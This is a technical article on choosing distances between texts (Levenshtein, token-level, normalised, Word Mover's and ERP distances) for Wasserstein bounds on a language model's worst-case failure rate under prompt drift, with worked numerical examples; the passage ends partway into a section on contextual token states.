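# Choosing a distance between texts for Wasserstein bounds on language model failure

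## How the cost of moving a prompt sets the worst-case failure rate

Developers usually test a language model on a fixed collection of prompts and report the share of wrong or unwanted answers as its failure rate. That rate holds for the collection, but people who later use the model type different prompts. They misspell a question about a medicine, add an irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem, or write from a country that the collection barely covers. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared real prompts using four measures of drift and found significant shifts over time, between user groups and across places.

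A Wasserstein bound is an upper limit on the model's failure rate across all distributions of prompts within a stated distance of the tested one. The method comes from distributionally robust optimisation, where one plans for the worst of a set of candidate probability distributions instead of assuming a single one.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions depends on the transport cost, c(x, y), which is the cost of moving one unit of probability from text x to text y. This cost could be the number of character edits, the number of changed words, or the distance between the vectors that a neural network assigns to the two texts. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which surveys the same mathematics in reinforcement learning, identifies the central difficulty as deciding which shifts to treat as plausible. For prompts, the transport cost largely determines which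 shifts count as plausible, whether or not the tester considered this when choosing it.

### The parts of the bound

The reference distribution is the distribution of prompts the developers tested the model on. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call it the nominal distribution and, without other information, give each of the N observed examples a weight of 1/N. Each prompt in a test set of 1,000 therefore has a probability of 0.001.

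The failure set A contains every text on which the model's output counts as a failure. It might include an arithmetic problem that the model gets wrong, a wording of "Which river runs through Prague?" that the model answers with "the Danube", and a harmless request, such as how to close a frozen program, that the model refuses. Whether an output is correct depends on the text the model actually receives. If "12 apples" becomes "13 apples", the right answer changes too, and a model that solves the new problem has not failed. The nominal failure rate is the share of reference prompts that already lie in A.

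A transport plan describes how to turn one distribution into another. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020) presents it as a table with a row for each starting point, a column for each destination, and the probability moved between them in each cell. Kuhn and colleagues use the older picture of reshaping one pile of dirt into another. The cost of a plan is the sum, over all cells, of the probability moved times the cost of that route. The optimal transport cost between the two distributions is the lowest cost of any plan.

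The Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every prompt distribution that can be reached from the reference distribution by moving prompts at an average cost of at most δ. Suppose the cost is the number of character edits and δ is 0.2. The ball then includes the distribution that results from making two edits in each of 10 prompts out of 100 (0.10 × 2 = 0.2), and the one that results from making 20 edits in a single prompt out of 100. The worst-case failure rate is the highest failure rate of any distribution in the ball.

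Researchers also define such sets without using a distance between texts. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) uses an f-divergence ball to search for instructions that hold up under shift. An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same text, regardless of how near different texts are to each other. Chen and Paschalidis point out that, under the usual definition, if the ball is centred on a finite sample, every distribution in it puts all its probability on that sample. Such a shift can change how often tested prompts occur, but it cannot introduce new ones. If none of 1,000 tested prompts fails, the worst-case failure rate is therefore zero at every radius. A Wasserstein ball does include shifts to untested prompts, but it requires choosing a distance between texts.

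### From distances to a failure rate

Searching through every distribution in a ball sounds hopeless. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, reduced the task to a search over a single number. Let f(y) be a loss attached to text y, let X be a prompt drawn from the reference distribution, and let E stand for the average over such prompts. Their duality theorem equates the highest average loss in the ball with

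**min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + E[ sup over y of ( f(y) − λ c(X, y) ) ] }**

where "sup" stands for the highest value over all texts y. The number λ works as a charge per unit of transport. For each tested prompt one looks for the text with the greatest loss after deducting the charge for getting there. One then averages over the prompts, adds λδ, and picks the λ that makes the total smallest. The only distribution in the formula is the reference distribution, from which the tester can draw samples.

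For failure rates, f(y) equals 1 if y lies in the failure set and 0 otherwise. Only two options then matter for a prompt that does not yet fail. It can stay where it is, which yields 0, or it can move to the nearest failing text, which yields 1 minus the charge for the trip. Write c(x, A) for the lowest transport cost from prompt x to any text in A, its distance to failure. The formula becomes

**worst-case failure rate = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + E[ (1 − λ c(X, A))⁺ ] }**

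with the raised plus sign turning negative values into zero. (For a model that answers with some randomness, f(y) can be the probability of failure on y. The general formula still applies, but the nearest failing text no longer settles the matter by itself.)

This formula depends on language, meaning and the model's behaviour only through c(X, A), one number per tested prompt. Two costs that give the same distances to failure therefore give the same worst-case rate, however much they differ elsewhere.

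In the formula, prompts that already fail count as failures without using any of the budget. The most damaging shift starts with the remaining prompts closest to failure, moves each to its nearest failing text, and continues to prompts farther away until the budget runs out. In Blanchet and Murthy's analysis, the best λ sets the cutoff, so prompts nearer to failure than 1/λ move and those farther away stay.

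An experiment in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) shows how much the probability of failure depends on which points are moved. Failure meant that a new point in a disk fell outside the convex hull of the observed points, roughly the region a rubber band around them would enclose. One shift used a budget of 0.001 to push the outermost points to the rim of the disk, which gave a failure probability of 0.0719. Many of those points were already outside the hull, so moving them did not make failure more likely. Using the same budget to move points close to the hull's boundary raised the probability to 0.1178.

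### A worked example in character edits

The numbers in this example are invented. Let the transport cost be the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Suppose the tester knows each prompt's distance to failure.

| Share of prompts | Edits to the nearest failure | Budget needed to move the whole group | Worst-case rate once the group has moved |
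|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 4% | 2 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 15% | 10 | 1.50 | 20% |
| 80% | 40 | 32.00 | 100% |

A radius of 0.2 allows an average of one edit for every five prompts. The 1% of prompts that already fail need no edits. Moving the 4% that are two edits from failure uses 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 of the radius, which leaves 0.12. The next closest prompts need ten edits each, so the remaining 0.12 is enough to move another 0.12 / 10 = 1.2% of prompts. The worst-case failure rate is therefore 1 + 4 + 1.2 = 6.2%.

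Only part of the 15% group moves, which is allowed. Gaspard Monge, who first posed the transport problem in the eighteenth century, sent everything at a source to one destination, but the modern definition follows Leonid Kantorovich, who later allowed sources to split their material. Blanchet and Murthy use a weighted coin toss to decide whether each prompt in a group exactly at the cut-off moves. Here each prompt in the 15% group moves with probability (0.2 − 0.08) / (1.58 − 0.08) = 0.08, and 8% of 15% is again 1.2%. Partial moves like this are normal with a finite test set.

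The dual formula gives the same figure at λ = 1/10. The term λδ is 0.02. The prompts that already fail contribute 0.01, and the 4% group contributes 0.04 × (1 − 2/10) = 0.032. The groups at 10 and 40 edits contribute nothing, since 1 − 10/10 is zero and 1 − 40/10 is negative. The total is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.032 = 0.062, or 6.2%. A badly chosen λ only loosens the bound. For example, λ = 1/2 gives 11%, and λ = 1/40 gives 16.55%.

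As the radius grows, the worst-case failure rate climbs fast and then slows. The first 0.08 of radius adds 4 percentage points, and the next 1.5 adds 15. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves that, in general, the worst-case value never falls as the radius increases and is concave, so each extra unit of radius adds at most as much as the one before. Past a radius of 33.58, the average distance to failure in this example, the bound is 100% and carries no information.

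Now suppose the distance counts changed words instead, with the same model, prompts and failure set. Suppose also that the ten edits in the 15% group all fall within one long word, so those prompts are one word from failure. The two edits in the 4% group fall in separate words, so those prompts are two words away, and the remaining 80% need eight changed words. With a radius of 0.2, moving the whole 15% group uses 0.15, and the remaining 0.05 moves another 2.5% of prompts, from the 4% group. The worst-case rate is 1 + 15 + 2.5 = 18.5%.

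Part of the gap between 6.2% and 18.5% comes from units, because a fifth of a word is more text than a fifth of a character. Units cannot explain the whole gap, because the two costs rank prompts differently by how close they are to failure, and rescaling the radius does not change either ranking.

### An average budget or a limit on every prompt

Because the radius limits the average distance moved, a shift may leave most prompts unchanged and move a few very far. Work on adversarial robustness, the study of inputs altered to cause errors, often limits each input's movement to at most ε instead. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) defines an adversary of this kind, and *Distributionally Robust Bottleneck Combinatorial Problems* (2020) describes the resulting worst case, in which each of N points lies within the permitted distance of one of the N observed examples. The distributions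 allowed under this limit form an ∞-Wasserstein ball.

The worst-case rate under this rule can be calculated without λ. Zhang and colleagues show that it equals the share of reference prompts whose distance to failure is at most ε. In the invented example, the rate is 5% at ε = 2 and stays there until ε reaches 10, where it jumps to 20%. The average-budget rate, by contrast, rises steadily with the radius.

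In the example, an average budget of 2 edits gives a worst-case failure rate of 21.05%, while a limit of 2 edits on every prompt gives 5%. At 10 edits, the rates are 41.05% and 20%. An average budget never gives a lower worst-case rate than the same limit on every prompt, because any shift that keeps every move within ε also keeps the average within ε. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) includes a case where the two rules give different error rates. One class of data is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the other is all at 0, and the budget is 3/4. An adversary with an average budget can make the classes indistinguishable and force an error rate of 1/2. With a limit on each point, the best classifier errs 3/8 of the time.

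An average budget seems to better describe a change in who uses the model, because a new group of users replaces some prompts completely and leaves the others as they were. A limit per prompt suits noise that changes every prompt a little, such as typos made on a phone. Anyone who reports a worst-case failure rate has to say which rule they used, because "within two edits" could mean two edits on average or at most two edits to each prompt.

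### What the theorem requires of a cost

Blanchet and Murthy assume that the cost is never negative, is zero only between identical points, and is lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity means that if a sequence of points approaches y, the cost of reaching y is no higher than the limit of the costs of reaching those points. This rules out some costs on continuous spaces, but if we treat texts as isolated points, no sequence of different texts approaches another text, so every cost satisfies the condition.

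The cost does not have to be symmetric. If users leave out details more often than they invent them, a tester might assign a cost of 1 to deleting a word and 3 to inserting one, and the formula still holds. The cost also does not have to satisfy the triangle inequality, under which a direct route never costs more than a detour. Squared distance is a common choice in the field even though it violates this rule, since two steps of length 1 cost 2 in total while a single step of length 2 costs 4.

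A cost that meets the basic conditions and has both of these further properties is a ground metric. The optimal transport cost is then a distance between distributions. For example, if the prompts drifted by 0.1 between January and March and by another 0.1 between March and June, the drift over the whole period is at most 0.2. The failure-rate formula still holds without the triangle inequality, but adding the two drifts no longer guarantees a bound on the total.

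Zhang and colleagues make even fewer assumptions. Apart from technical measurability conditions, which finite test sets satisfy, their proof requires only that leaving a text unchanged has zero cost. It therefore covers costs that are zero between different texts, as happens with sentence embeddings. It also allows infinite costs, so a tester can forbid some moves. Several earlier proofs assumed that the data lie in a convex region of ordinary vector space, where the midpoint of any two points is also a possible data point, but prompts have no midpoints.

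A cost can meet the conditions and still be uninformative. If it allows arbitrarily small steps, the worst-case failure rate can be 100% at any positive radius. Zhang and colleagues give an example on the number line in which all the probability sits at 0 and every other point counts as a failure, so there are failures arbitrarily close to 0. Counting character edits prevents this because a prompt that does not fail is at least one edit from any prompt that does, so a radius of 0.2 adds at most 20 percentage points to the nominal rate.

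### Which texts a prompt may become

The distance to failure is the lowest cost of moving a prompt into the failure set, so it depends on which destinations are permitted. Kuhn and colleagues restrict the destinations in their definition of the Wasserstein ball, which includes only distributions on a set known to contain all possible data. If the data are prices, for instance, the set can exclude negative numbers. For prompts, the tester can permit every string of characters or only strings that some user might plausibly send.

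Allowing every possible text as a prompt has large effects even at a small radius. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes that if the metric is always finite, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to any outcome. This is an advantage in that paper, which deals with rare events missing from the data. For prompts, the same property lets in random punctuation and half-deleted words. *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2018), which studies decisions that must satisfy their constraints with high probability, expands the permitted set to the whole space to make the mathematics easier. The paper acknowledges that this makes the results over-conservative, which the choice of radius then has to offset.

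In the invented example, suppose that the failing texts two edits away from the 4% group are strings that nobody would send, and that the nearest plausible failing prompts are 12 edits away. The 15% group, at ten edits, is now the closest to failing prompts. The budget of 0.2 can move 0.2 / 10 = 2% of prompts. The worst-case rate is then 3%, less than half the earlier rate, although the cost, the radius and the model are unchanged.

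Removing destinations can lengthen a prompt's distance to failure but never shorten it, so a narrower set always gives an equal or lower worst-case failure rate. A tester who wants a reassuring number can get one by being strict about which texts count as plausible. Real prompts contain typing errors, pasted fragments and mixtures of languages, and a definition that excludes them excludes part of the drift that the bound is meant to cover. The definition also can't be checked against the true distribution of texts, which is unknown. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* raises this difficulty for measuring shift in general. The restriction can also be written into the cost, by giving any move to a forbidden text infinite cost, so a tester who names the cost but omits the allowed destinations has not fully specified it.

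### The order of work

The tester first chooses a transport cost and the texts a prompt may be moved to. The tester then checks whether small costs correspond to small changes in meaning and whether the model's failures lie close to ordinary prompts. These checks should come before any failure rate is computed, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the cost that gives the more favorable result.

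The tester then bounds the distance from each reference prompt to the nearest failure. The exact distance is rarely available, because testers find failing texts by running the model and can't list them all. Finding a failing text puts an upper limit on the distance, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case rate. Proving that no failure lies within some distance gives an upper bound on the rate. The tester next sets the radius, in the units of the chosen cost, after which the calculation is easy. The published rate should be accompanied by the cost, the texts to which prompts may be moved, the radius, and the rule for how the radius limits those moves, since changing any of them can change the rate.

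## Distances computed from characters, words and tokens

The simplest transport costs are counts of changes to the text itself. A tester can compute them without a neural network and check short cases by hand.

### Counting edits

The number of character edits in the earlier worked example is a Levenshtein distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, define it by a recursion that works from the front of both sequences. Write x′ for the sequence x without its first symbol. Then:

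- If one sequence is empty, Lev(x, y) is the length of the other.
- If x and y start with the same symbol, Lev(x, y) = Lev(x′, y′).
- Otherwise, Lev(x, y) = 1 + min{ Lev(x′, y′), Lev(x′, y), Lev(x, y′) }.

The terms inside the minimum correspond to substituting the first symbol of x, deleting it, and inserting the first symbol of y in front of it.

For example, a user might type "does" instead of "dose". Each cell below gives the distance between the remaining letters of "dose" (on the left) and those of "does" (on top).

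| | does | oes | es | s | (empty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dose** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **ose** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **se** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **e** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **(empty)** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm fills the table from the bottom right. The strings "se" and "es" start with different letters, and the three neighbouring cells all hold 1, so their distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The strings "ose" and "oes" share their first letter, so their distance is also 2, and the same applies to "dose" and "does". The two edits are deleting the "s" and inserting it again after the "e". For two prompts of 500 characters, the table has about 250,000 cells, which a computer fills in a fraction of a second.

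Levenshtein distance is a ground metric. It is zero only between identical texts, it is symmetric because any sequence of edits can be reversed in the same number of edits, and it satisfies the triangle inequality because editing x into y and then y into z is one way of editing x into z.

Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. It is undefined for sequences of different lengths, so a tester who uses it as a transport cost has to set the cost of moving between them to infinity, which the duality theorem allows. A prompt with one letter deleted then lies outside every ball around the original. Hamming distance can also be large when text has only shifted. The strings "abcdef" and "bcdefa" differ in all six positions, although two edits turn one into the other. Its advantage is that it keeps the input length fixed, which many methods for proving robustness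 need, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain.

### Weights and block moves

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) lists four core types of typing error: replacement, insertion, deletion and transposition, in which two neighbouring characters change places. The Levenshtein distance is 1 for each of the first three and 2 for a transposition, such as "dose" for "does". A tester who regards a transposition as a single error can add it as an operation that counts as 1.

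Replacements usually involve an adjacent key, which suggests giving adjacent-key substitutions a lower weight. The typo generator in the same paper uses the keyboard layout of each language, and a tester could take the weights from such layouts. However, these weights can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose replacing a letter with a neighbouring one has weight 0.3 and any other substitution has weight 1. On an English keyboard "q" is next to "w" and "w" is next to "e", so going from "q" to "e" has weight 1 directly but only 0.6 through "w". The recursion edits each symbol at most once, so it returns 1. To fix this, the tester can first find the chain of substitutions with the lowest total weight between every pair of letters, then use those totals as the weights.

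All of these distances are large when text is moved. Suppose a user puts "The train leaves at noon." after the question instead of before it. Deleting the sentence and its space and retyping them takes 52 character edits, and there may be no much shorter sequence of edits. An edit distance with block moves counts moving a contiguous stretch of text as one operation. This seems right for prompts assembled from pasted pieces, but computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so in practice one uses an approximation.

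### Characters, words or tokens

The recursion works on any symbols, so the tester has to choose what counts as a symbol. A program called a tokenizer splits a language model's input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers and tested them on questions that native speakers had altered in realistic ways. For example, a Turkish question about the number of minutes in two hours has one wrong letter, "saatdeki" for "saatteki". The last column below gives the Levenshtein distance between the two token sequences.

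| Tokenizer | "saatteki" | "saatdeki" | Token edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | saat, teki | saat, deki | 1 |
| GPT-4o | s, aat, te, ki | s, aat, de, ki | 1 |
| Qwen-3 | sa, atte, ki | sa, at, de, ki | 2 |
| Llama-3.2 | sa, atte, ki | sa, at, deki | 2 |
| Gemma-2 | sa, atte, ki | saat, de, ki | 2 |
| TokenMonster | sa, at, tek, i | sa, a, td, ek, i | 3 |

The error is one edit in characters, one in words, and one to three in tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer does not always give the fewest edits. When a user writes "inekin" for "ineğin" ("the cow's"), the tokens change from "ine, ğ, in" to "ine, kin", which takes two edits.

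Such changes are common in some languages. *SuTRA* (2026) applied small spelling and suffix changes to 10,000 words each in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati and compared the tokens before and after. Under byte-pair encoding, a widely used method that builds a vocabulary by merging frequent pairs of symbols, the average overlap was 0.386 for Hindi, 0.305 for Marathi and 0.319 for Gujarati, where 1 means identical sets of tokens. These figures are for single words. Most tokenizers first split text at spaces, so a typo in one word normally doesn't change the tokens of the other words.

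The token distance between numbers also depends on the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues note that GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes, turning "1337" into "133" and "7". Adding a 2 in front produces "213" and "37", so one extra digit changes both tokens. With a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits, the same change would be one insertion.

Counting tokens measures the change in the input the model receives. But it ties the radius to one tokenizer, so a radius of 0.2 token edits means different things for Qwen-3 and GPT-4o. Character and word counts are better for comparing models because they don't depend on the model.

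A token distance can also be zero between different texts. The tokenizers of XGLM and mBERT replace the emoji for Japan's flag with a single token used for anything unknown. If France's flag is also missing from the vocabulary, then "What is the capital of 🇯🇵?" and "What is the capital of 🇫🇷?" are at distance zero. Tokenizers that fall back on single bytes avoid this.

Conversely, one text can have several token sequences. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) distinguishes typos, which change the visible text, from changes to the segmentation alone. Users can't normally choose the segmentation, so a distance between texts should be computed from the tokenizer's default sequence for each text. In the paper's arithmetic and general-knowledge problems, typos change only the wording of the problem, not the system prompt or answer-format markers. In its programming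 tasks, they change only the written description of the function. A tester can apply the same restriction by assigning an infinite distance to edits elsewhere.

A tester can't predict from any of these units which edits will make a model fail. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made six of the fourteen *TokSuite* models fail, even though each word has its own token. Those models are small, with about a billion parameters, and stronger ones may well answer correctly despite the error.

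### Dividing by length

Dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer text breaks the triangle inequality. The division adjusts for length, since ten edits are a lot in a prompt of 20 characters and hardly noticeable in one of 2,000. Turning "ab" into "ba" takes two edits, so the normalized distance is 2/2 = 1. Inserting an "a" turns "ab" into "aba", and deleting the first "a" then gives "ba". Each step is one edit and the longer text has three letters, so the two distances add up to 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is less than the direct distance.

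Andrés Marzal and Enrique Vidal proposed a better version in 1993. They divide the total weight of the edits in each editing route by the number of steps, counting letters left unchanged as steps, and take the lowest ratio. To turn "ab" into "ba", one can delete the "a", keep the "b" and insert an "a", which is two edits in three steps, or 2/3, so the detour is no longer shorter. Fisman, Grogin and Margalit (2022), in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric*, proved that this distance satisfies the triangle inequality when all edits have the same weight. The inequality can fail when the weights differ, so a tester who wants both keyboard weights and normalisation can't rely on the result.

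Either way of normalising caps the distance between any two texts at 1, so a shift with a radius of 0.2 can move at least 20% of the prompts to any permitted text. If the model fails on even one permitted text, the worst-case failure rate is therefore at least 20 percentage points above the nominal rate, or 100% if that is lower. With plain character edits, the same radius adds at most 20 points. A normalised distance needs a much smaller radius to be informative, because two edits in a prompt of 200 characters give a distance of only 0.01.

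### What edit counts get wrong

An edit distance counts changes to characters or words, so by definition it can be small between texts with different meanings. Turning "Which of these foods is safe for dogs?" into "Which of these foods is not safe for dogs?" takes four character edits, or one word edit. The bound remains valid, since a correct answer to the new question is not a failure. But the radius becomes harder to interpret, because a radius the tester meant to cover a few typos also covers a different question.

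Rewording a question faithfully can take far more edits. "How do I close a frozen program?" has 32 characters. "An app has stopped responding. What is the way to shut it down?" has 63, so at least 31 edits separate them. At a radius of 0.2, a shift could reword no more than about 0.6% of prompts in this way. Altıntaş and colleagues provide a more extreme case. People without a Chinese keyboard may type a Chinese question in Pinyin, its spelling in Latin letters. This replaces nearly every character, and it cut the accuracy of the fourteen models by 60% on average, relative to the original questions. An edit distance therefore puts ordinary changes that can make a model fail far from the original prompts.

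The number of edits also grows with the length of the text. If people mistype one character in a hundred, a prompt of 100 characters moves by about one edit and a prompt of 3,000 characters by about 30. In real drift, long prompts therefore use most of the budget for average distance. The most damaging shift instead uses that budget to move the prompts closest to failure. Short prompts are more vulnerable to this shift because two texts are never further apart than the length of the longer one, so a short prompt is close to every short text on which the model fails.

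### Pricing words by their vectors

If substitutions were weighted by how related the words are, replacing "close" with "shut" would add less to the distance than replacing it with "bake". Word vectors can provide these weights. Word2vec, the best-known method, trains a small neural network to predict the neighbours of each word, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings.

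Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, used these vectors to build Word Mover's Distance. They drop very common words such as "the" and give each remaining word a weight equal to its share of the text. Let p_i be the weight of word i in the first text, q_j the weight of word j in the second, and w(i, j) the straight-line distance between their vectors. The unknowns T_ij state how much of word i goes to word j. The distance is the solution of a linear programme:

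**minimise Σ_ij T_ij w(i, j), subject to Σ_j T_ij = p_i, Σ_i T_ij = q_j and T_ij ≥ 0**

This optimal transport problem moves words between two texts. Its solution is a single number for the pair, which can serve as c(x, y) for a Wasserstein ball, which is defined by moving whole prompts.

With "the" removed, "close the program" has two words of weight 1/2 each, and "shut the frozen app" has three of weight 1/3 each. Each cell below gives an invented distance between two words, followed by the weight that the best transport plan moves between them.

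| | shut (1/3) | frozen (1/3) | app (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **close (1/2)** | 0.6, sends 1/3 | 1.1, sends 1/6 | 1.3, sends 0 |
| **program (1/2)** | 1.3, sends 0 | 1.2, sends 1/6 | 0.7, sends 1/3 |

All the mass for "shut" comes from "close", all the mass for "app" comes from "program", and the remaining mass from both goes to "frozen". The total is 0.200 + 0.183 + 0.200 + 0.233 = 0.817. Taking more of the mass for "frozen" from "close" would shorten that move by 0.1, but part of the mass for "shut" would then have to come from "program", at a distance of 1.3 instead of 0.6.

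Using real vectors, Kusner and colleagues measured the distance from "The President greets the press in Chicago" to two other sentences. The distance was 1.07 to "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" and 1.63 to "The band gave a concert in Japan". Neither shares a content word with the original, so a count of shared content words rates the two as equally distant.

### Running cost and relaxations

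Solving the programme takes time of order p³ log p, where p is the number of different words in the texts. Kusner and colleagues give two lower bounds that are faster to compute. The word centroid distance is the distance between the average word vectors of the two texts, and it takes time of order dp for vectors of dimension d. The relaxed Word Mover's Distance is the larger of two results, each found by dropping one of the two sets of equations so that every word in one text goes to its nearest word in the other. In the example, matching each word of the first text to its nearest word in the second gives 0.65, and matching in the other direction gives 0.80, so the relaxed distance is 0.80, slightly below the exact value of 0.817. Given the word distances, this takes time of order p².

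Underestimating the distances between texts can only make the computed worst-case failure rate too high, so the relaxed distance still gives a safe upper limit.

The relaxed distance works poorly for the pairs that matter here, a prompt and a slightly altered copy, because it matches any word present in both texts to itself at distance zero. "Dog dog cat" and "dog cat cat" therefore have a relaxed distance of zero, although a third of the weight has to move from "dog" to "cat". *Speeding up Word Mover's Distance and its variants* (Werner and Laber, 2019) describes a correction that first cancels the shared weight, then sends only the excess to the nearest different word. In this example, the correction recovers the exact distance.

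They also discuss a version that takes time proportional to the number of words, after storing the distance from every word in the vocabulary to its nearest word in every document. This suits a fixed library, but a search for failing prompts keeps producing new texts, and these distances would first have to be computed for each one. Wu, Yen and colleagues (2018), in *Word Mover's Embedding*, reduce the computation by describing each text through its distances to a set of short random documents. Their method approximates a similarity score derived from Word Mover's Distance, with no guarantee of whether it overestimates or underestimates the true distance, so it can't replace the relaxed distance in a safe bound.

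### Different prompts at distance zero

Word Mover's Distance, which Kusner and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both call a metric, is a metric on collections of weighted words but only a pseudometric on texts, because many texts give the same collection. For example, "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words with the same weights, so no word has to move and the distance is zero.

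Dropping common words makes this worse. Kusner and colleagues used the SMART list of stop words, which includes "not", so the question about foods that are safe for dogs and the one about foods that are not safe are also at distance zero. They dropped words that have no word2vec vector too, which removes misspelled names and rare technical terms. Two questions that differ only in the name of a medicine would be at distance zero if neither name were in the vocabulary.

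The failure-rate formula still applies when different texts can be at distance zero, but it can then count a correctly answered prompt as a failure even at radius zero. Suppose a model answers a question about "dog bites man" correctly and the same question about "man bites dog" incorrectly. Word Mover's Distance between the two prompts is zero, so the first also counts as a failure. If the tester allows a prompt to become any string, every reordering of its words is also at distance zero. The model is likely to fail on some of these, so the worst-case failure rate could approach 100% at radius zero. Word Mover's Distance is therefore hardly usable for this purpose without a strict rule about which texts a prompt may become.

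### The re-evaluation by Sato and colleagues

Kusner and colleagues tested Word Mover's Distance by using it to sort documents by subject on eight datasets. They gave each test document the most common label among its nearest neighbours and compared the error rate with that of older distances. On average, the error rate of Word Mover's Distance was 0.42 times that of bag-of-words, which compares how often each word occurs.

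Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2022), in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, found that most of this gain arose because the original comparison gave the older methods raw word counts, while Word Mover's Distance used each word's share of the text. Raw counts put a long and a short document far apart even when they discuss the same subject. Sato and colleagues instead divided each document's counts by their total and used the sum of the absolute differences as the distance. The table gives the percentage of misclassified documents.

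| Dataset | Bag-of-words, raw counts | Bag-of-words, shares | TF-IDF, shares | Word Mover's Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bbcsport (sports news) | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| twitter (sentiment) | 34.2 | 30.0 | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| recipe (region of origin) | 60.0 | 43.4 | 40.1 | 42.9 |
| ohsumed (medical abstracts) | 61.6 | 44.1 | 37.8 | 44.5 |
| classic (academic papers) | 35.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
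| reuters (news) | 11.8 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| amazon (product reviews) | 28.2 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 57.7 | 29.1 | 25.9 | 26.8 |

TF-IDF does better than Word Mover's Distance on five of the eight datasets, and plain bag-of-words does better on two. On average, the error of Word Mover's Distance is 0.917 times that of bag-of-words with shares. The datasets contain duplicates, including 1,873 pairs in ohsumed, some of them with conflicting labels. Removing the duplicates raises the ratio to 0.952. On the original data, using TF-IDF weights inside Word Mover's Distance lowers the ratio to 0.804, compared with 0.861 for TF-IDF alone. Sato and colleagues consider the remaining gains of two to eight percent real, but these are much smaller than the sixty percent that the original comparison suggested.

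For prompts, the explanation from Sato and colleagues matters more than the error rates. They proved that bag-of-words with shares is the special case of Word Mover's Distance in which any two different words are the same distance apart. Real word vectors come close to this case. The words that the best plans matched in neighbouring documents were either identical, at distance zero, or around 1 apart, with little in between. Across all pairs of words in the reuters data, Werner and Laber found most distances close to the range from 1.2 to 1.4. "Obama" is 1.174 from "President" and 1.342 from "band". Sato and colleagues show how this affects short texts: "Obama greets" is closer to "band greets" than to "President speaks". Replacing one word with an unrelated one adds less distance than replacing two with near-synonyms, a fault that edit counts share.

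For most prompts, Word Mover's Distance roughly measures the share of content words that changed. Replacing one word with another at a distance of 1.2 moves a prompt with ten content words by 0.12 and a prompt with a hundred by 0.012. If changing a single word is enough to make the model fail, a long prompt is therefore closer to failure than a short one under this distance, whereas a word-level edit distance is the same for both. The experiments used document classification with word2vec, and Sato and colleagues saw much the same pattern with GloVe, another set of word vectors. These results don't show whether much better vectors would weaken the pattern.

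### Keeping the order of the words

ERP distance, short for edit distance with real penalty, combines vector prices with the recursion for Levenshtein distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues take it from work by Lei Chen and Raymond Ng in 2004 and use it to prove robustness to character edits, because a classifier's inner layers output sequences of vectors that Levenshtein distance can't usefully compare. Let a and b be the first vectors of two sequences. The recursion takes the cheapest of three steps:

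- delete a, at a cost of ‖a‖, the length of the vector
- insert b, at a cost of ‖b‖
- match a with b, at a cost of ‖a − b‖

The computation then continues with the remaining vectors. If each symbol is a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and a vector's size is its largest entry, then every insertion, deletion and substitution counts as 1 and the result equals the Levenshtein distance.

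Matches can't cross, so word order counts. Suppose that "dog", "bites" and "man" have vectors of length 1 and that "dog" and "man" are 0.9 apart (an invented figure). For "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", the lowest total comes from matching the words position by position, which gives a distance of 0.9 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.8. Word Mover's Distance between the two sentences is zero because it ignores word order.

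ERP distance still has some of the earlier problems. It is a sum, not an average, so it grows with the length of the text, and moving a whole sentence means deleting and reinserting all its words. Its insertion penalty also depends on how far the word's vector lies from the origin, which may be unrelated to how much the word changes the meaning. Adding the same vector to every word's vector changes all the insertion penalties but none of the substitution penalties. If "not" had a short vector, inserting it would add almost nothing to the distance.

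### Clouds of contextual token states

The vectors used so far are the same wherever a word occurs. Inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, each token position has a vector called a hidden state, which also depends on other tokens in the text. "Dog" has different hidden states in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so a distance can treat a text as an unordered collection of hidden states and still respond to word order.

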